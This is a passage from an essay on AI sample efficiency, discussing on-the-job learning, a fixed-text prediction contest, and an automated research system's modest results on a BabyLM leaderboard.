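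This is a good objection to the idea that AI could master every profession without leaving the data centre, but it is less convincing about efficiency itself. People learn a job by starting work, making mistakes and improving, without complete records of other people doing it. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could do the same, with its employer supplying the real problems. AI companies also aren't isolated from real work, because their customers already use their models for it, though those customers may not agree to share the data.

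Researchers also have a good test for one part of the problem. They can train a model on a fixed amount of text and measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen, as the Slowrun contest does. The experiments can be small, and a computer can score them immediately, so this is the kind of work AI does best. Qiushi Engine, the automated system that led a BabyLM leaderboard, has had some success at it, though its small lead is far short of the improvement needed to match a child.

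Methods that work in small models may fail in large ones, and testing them at full scale takes a lot of time and computing power. Learning on the job is even harder to study, because it may take weeks of real work to find out whether a new method has made a model better at its job. Automated researchers will therefore probably learn how to get more out of a fixed collection of text well before they learn how to make a model improve with experience.
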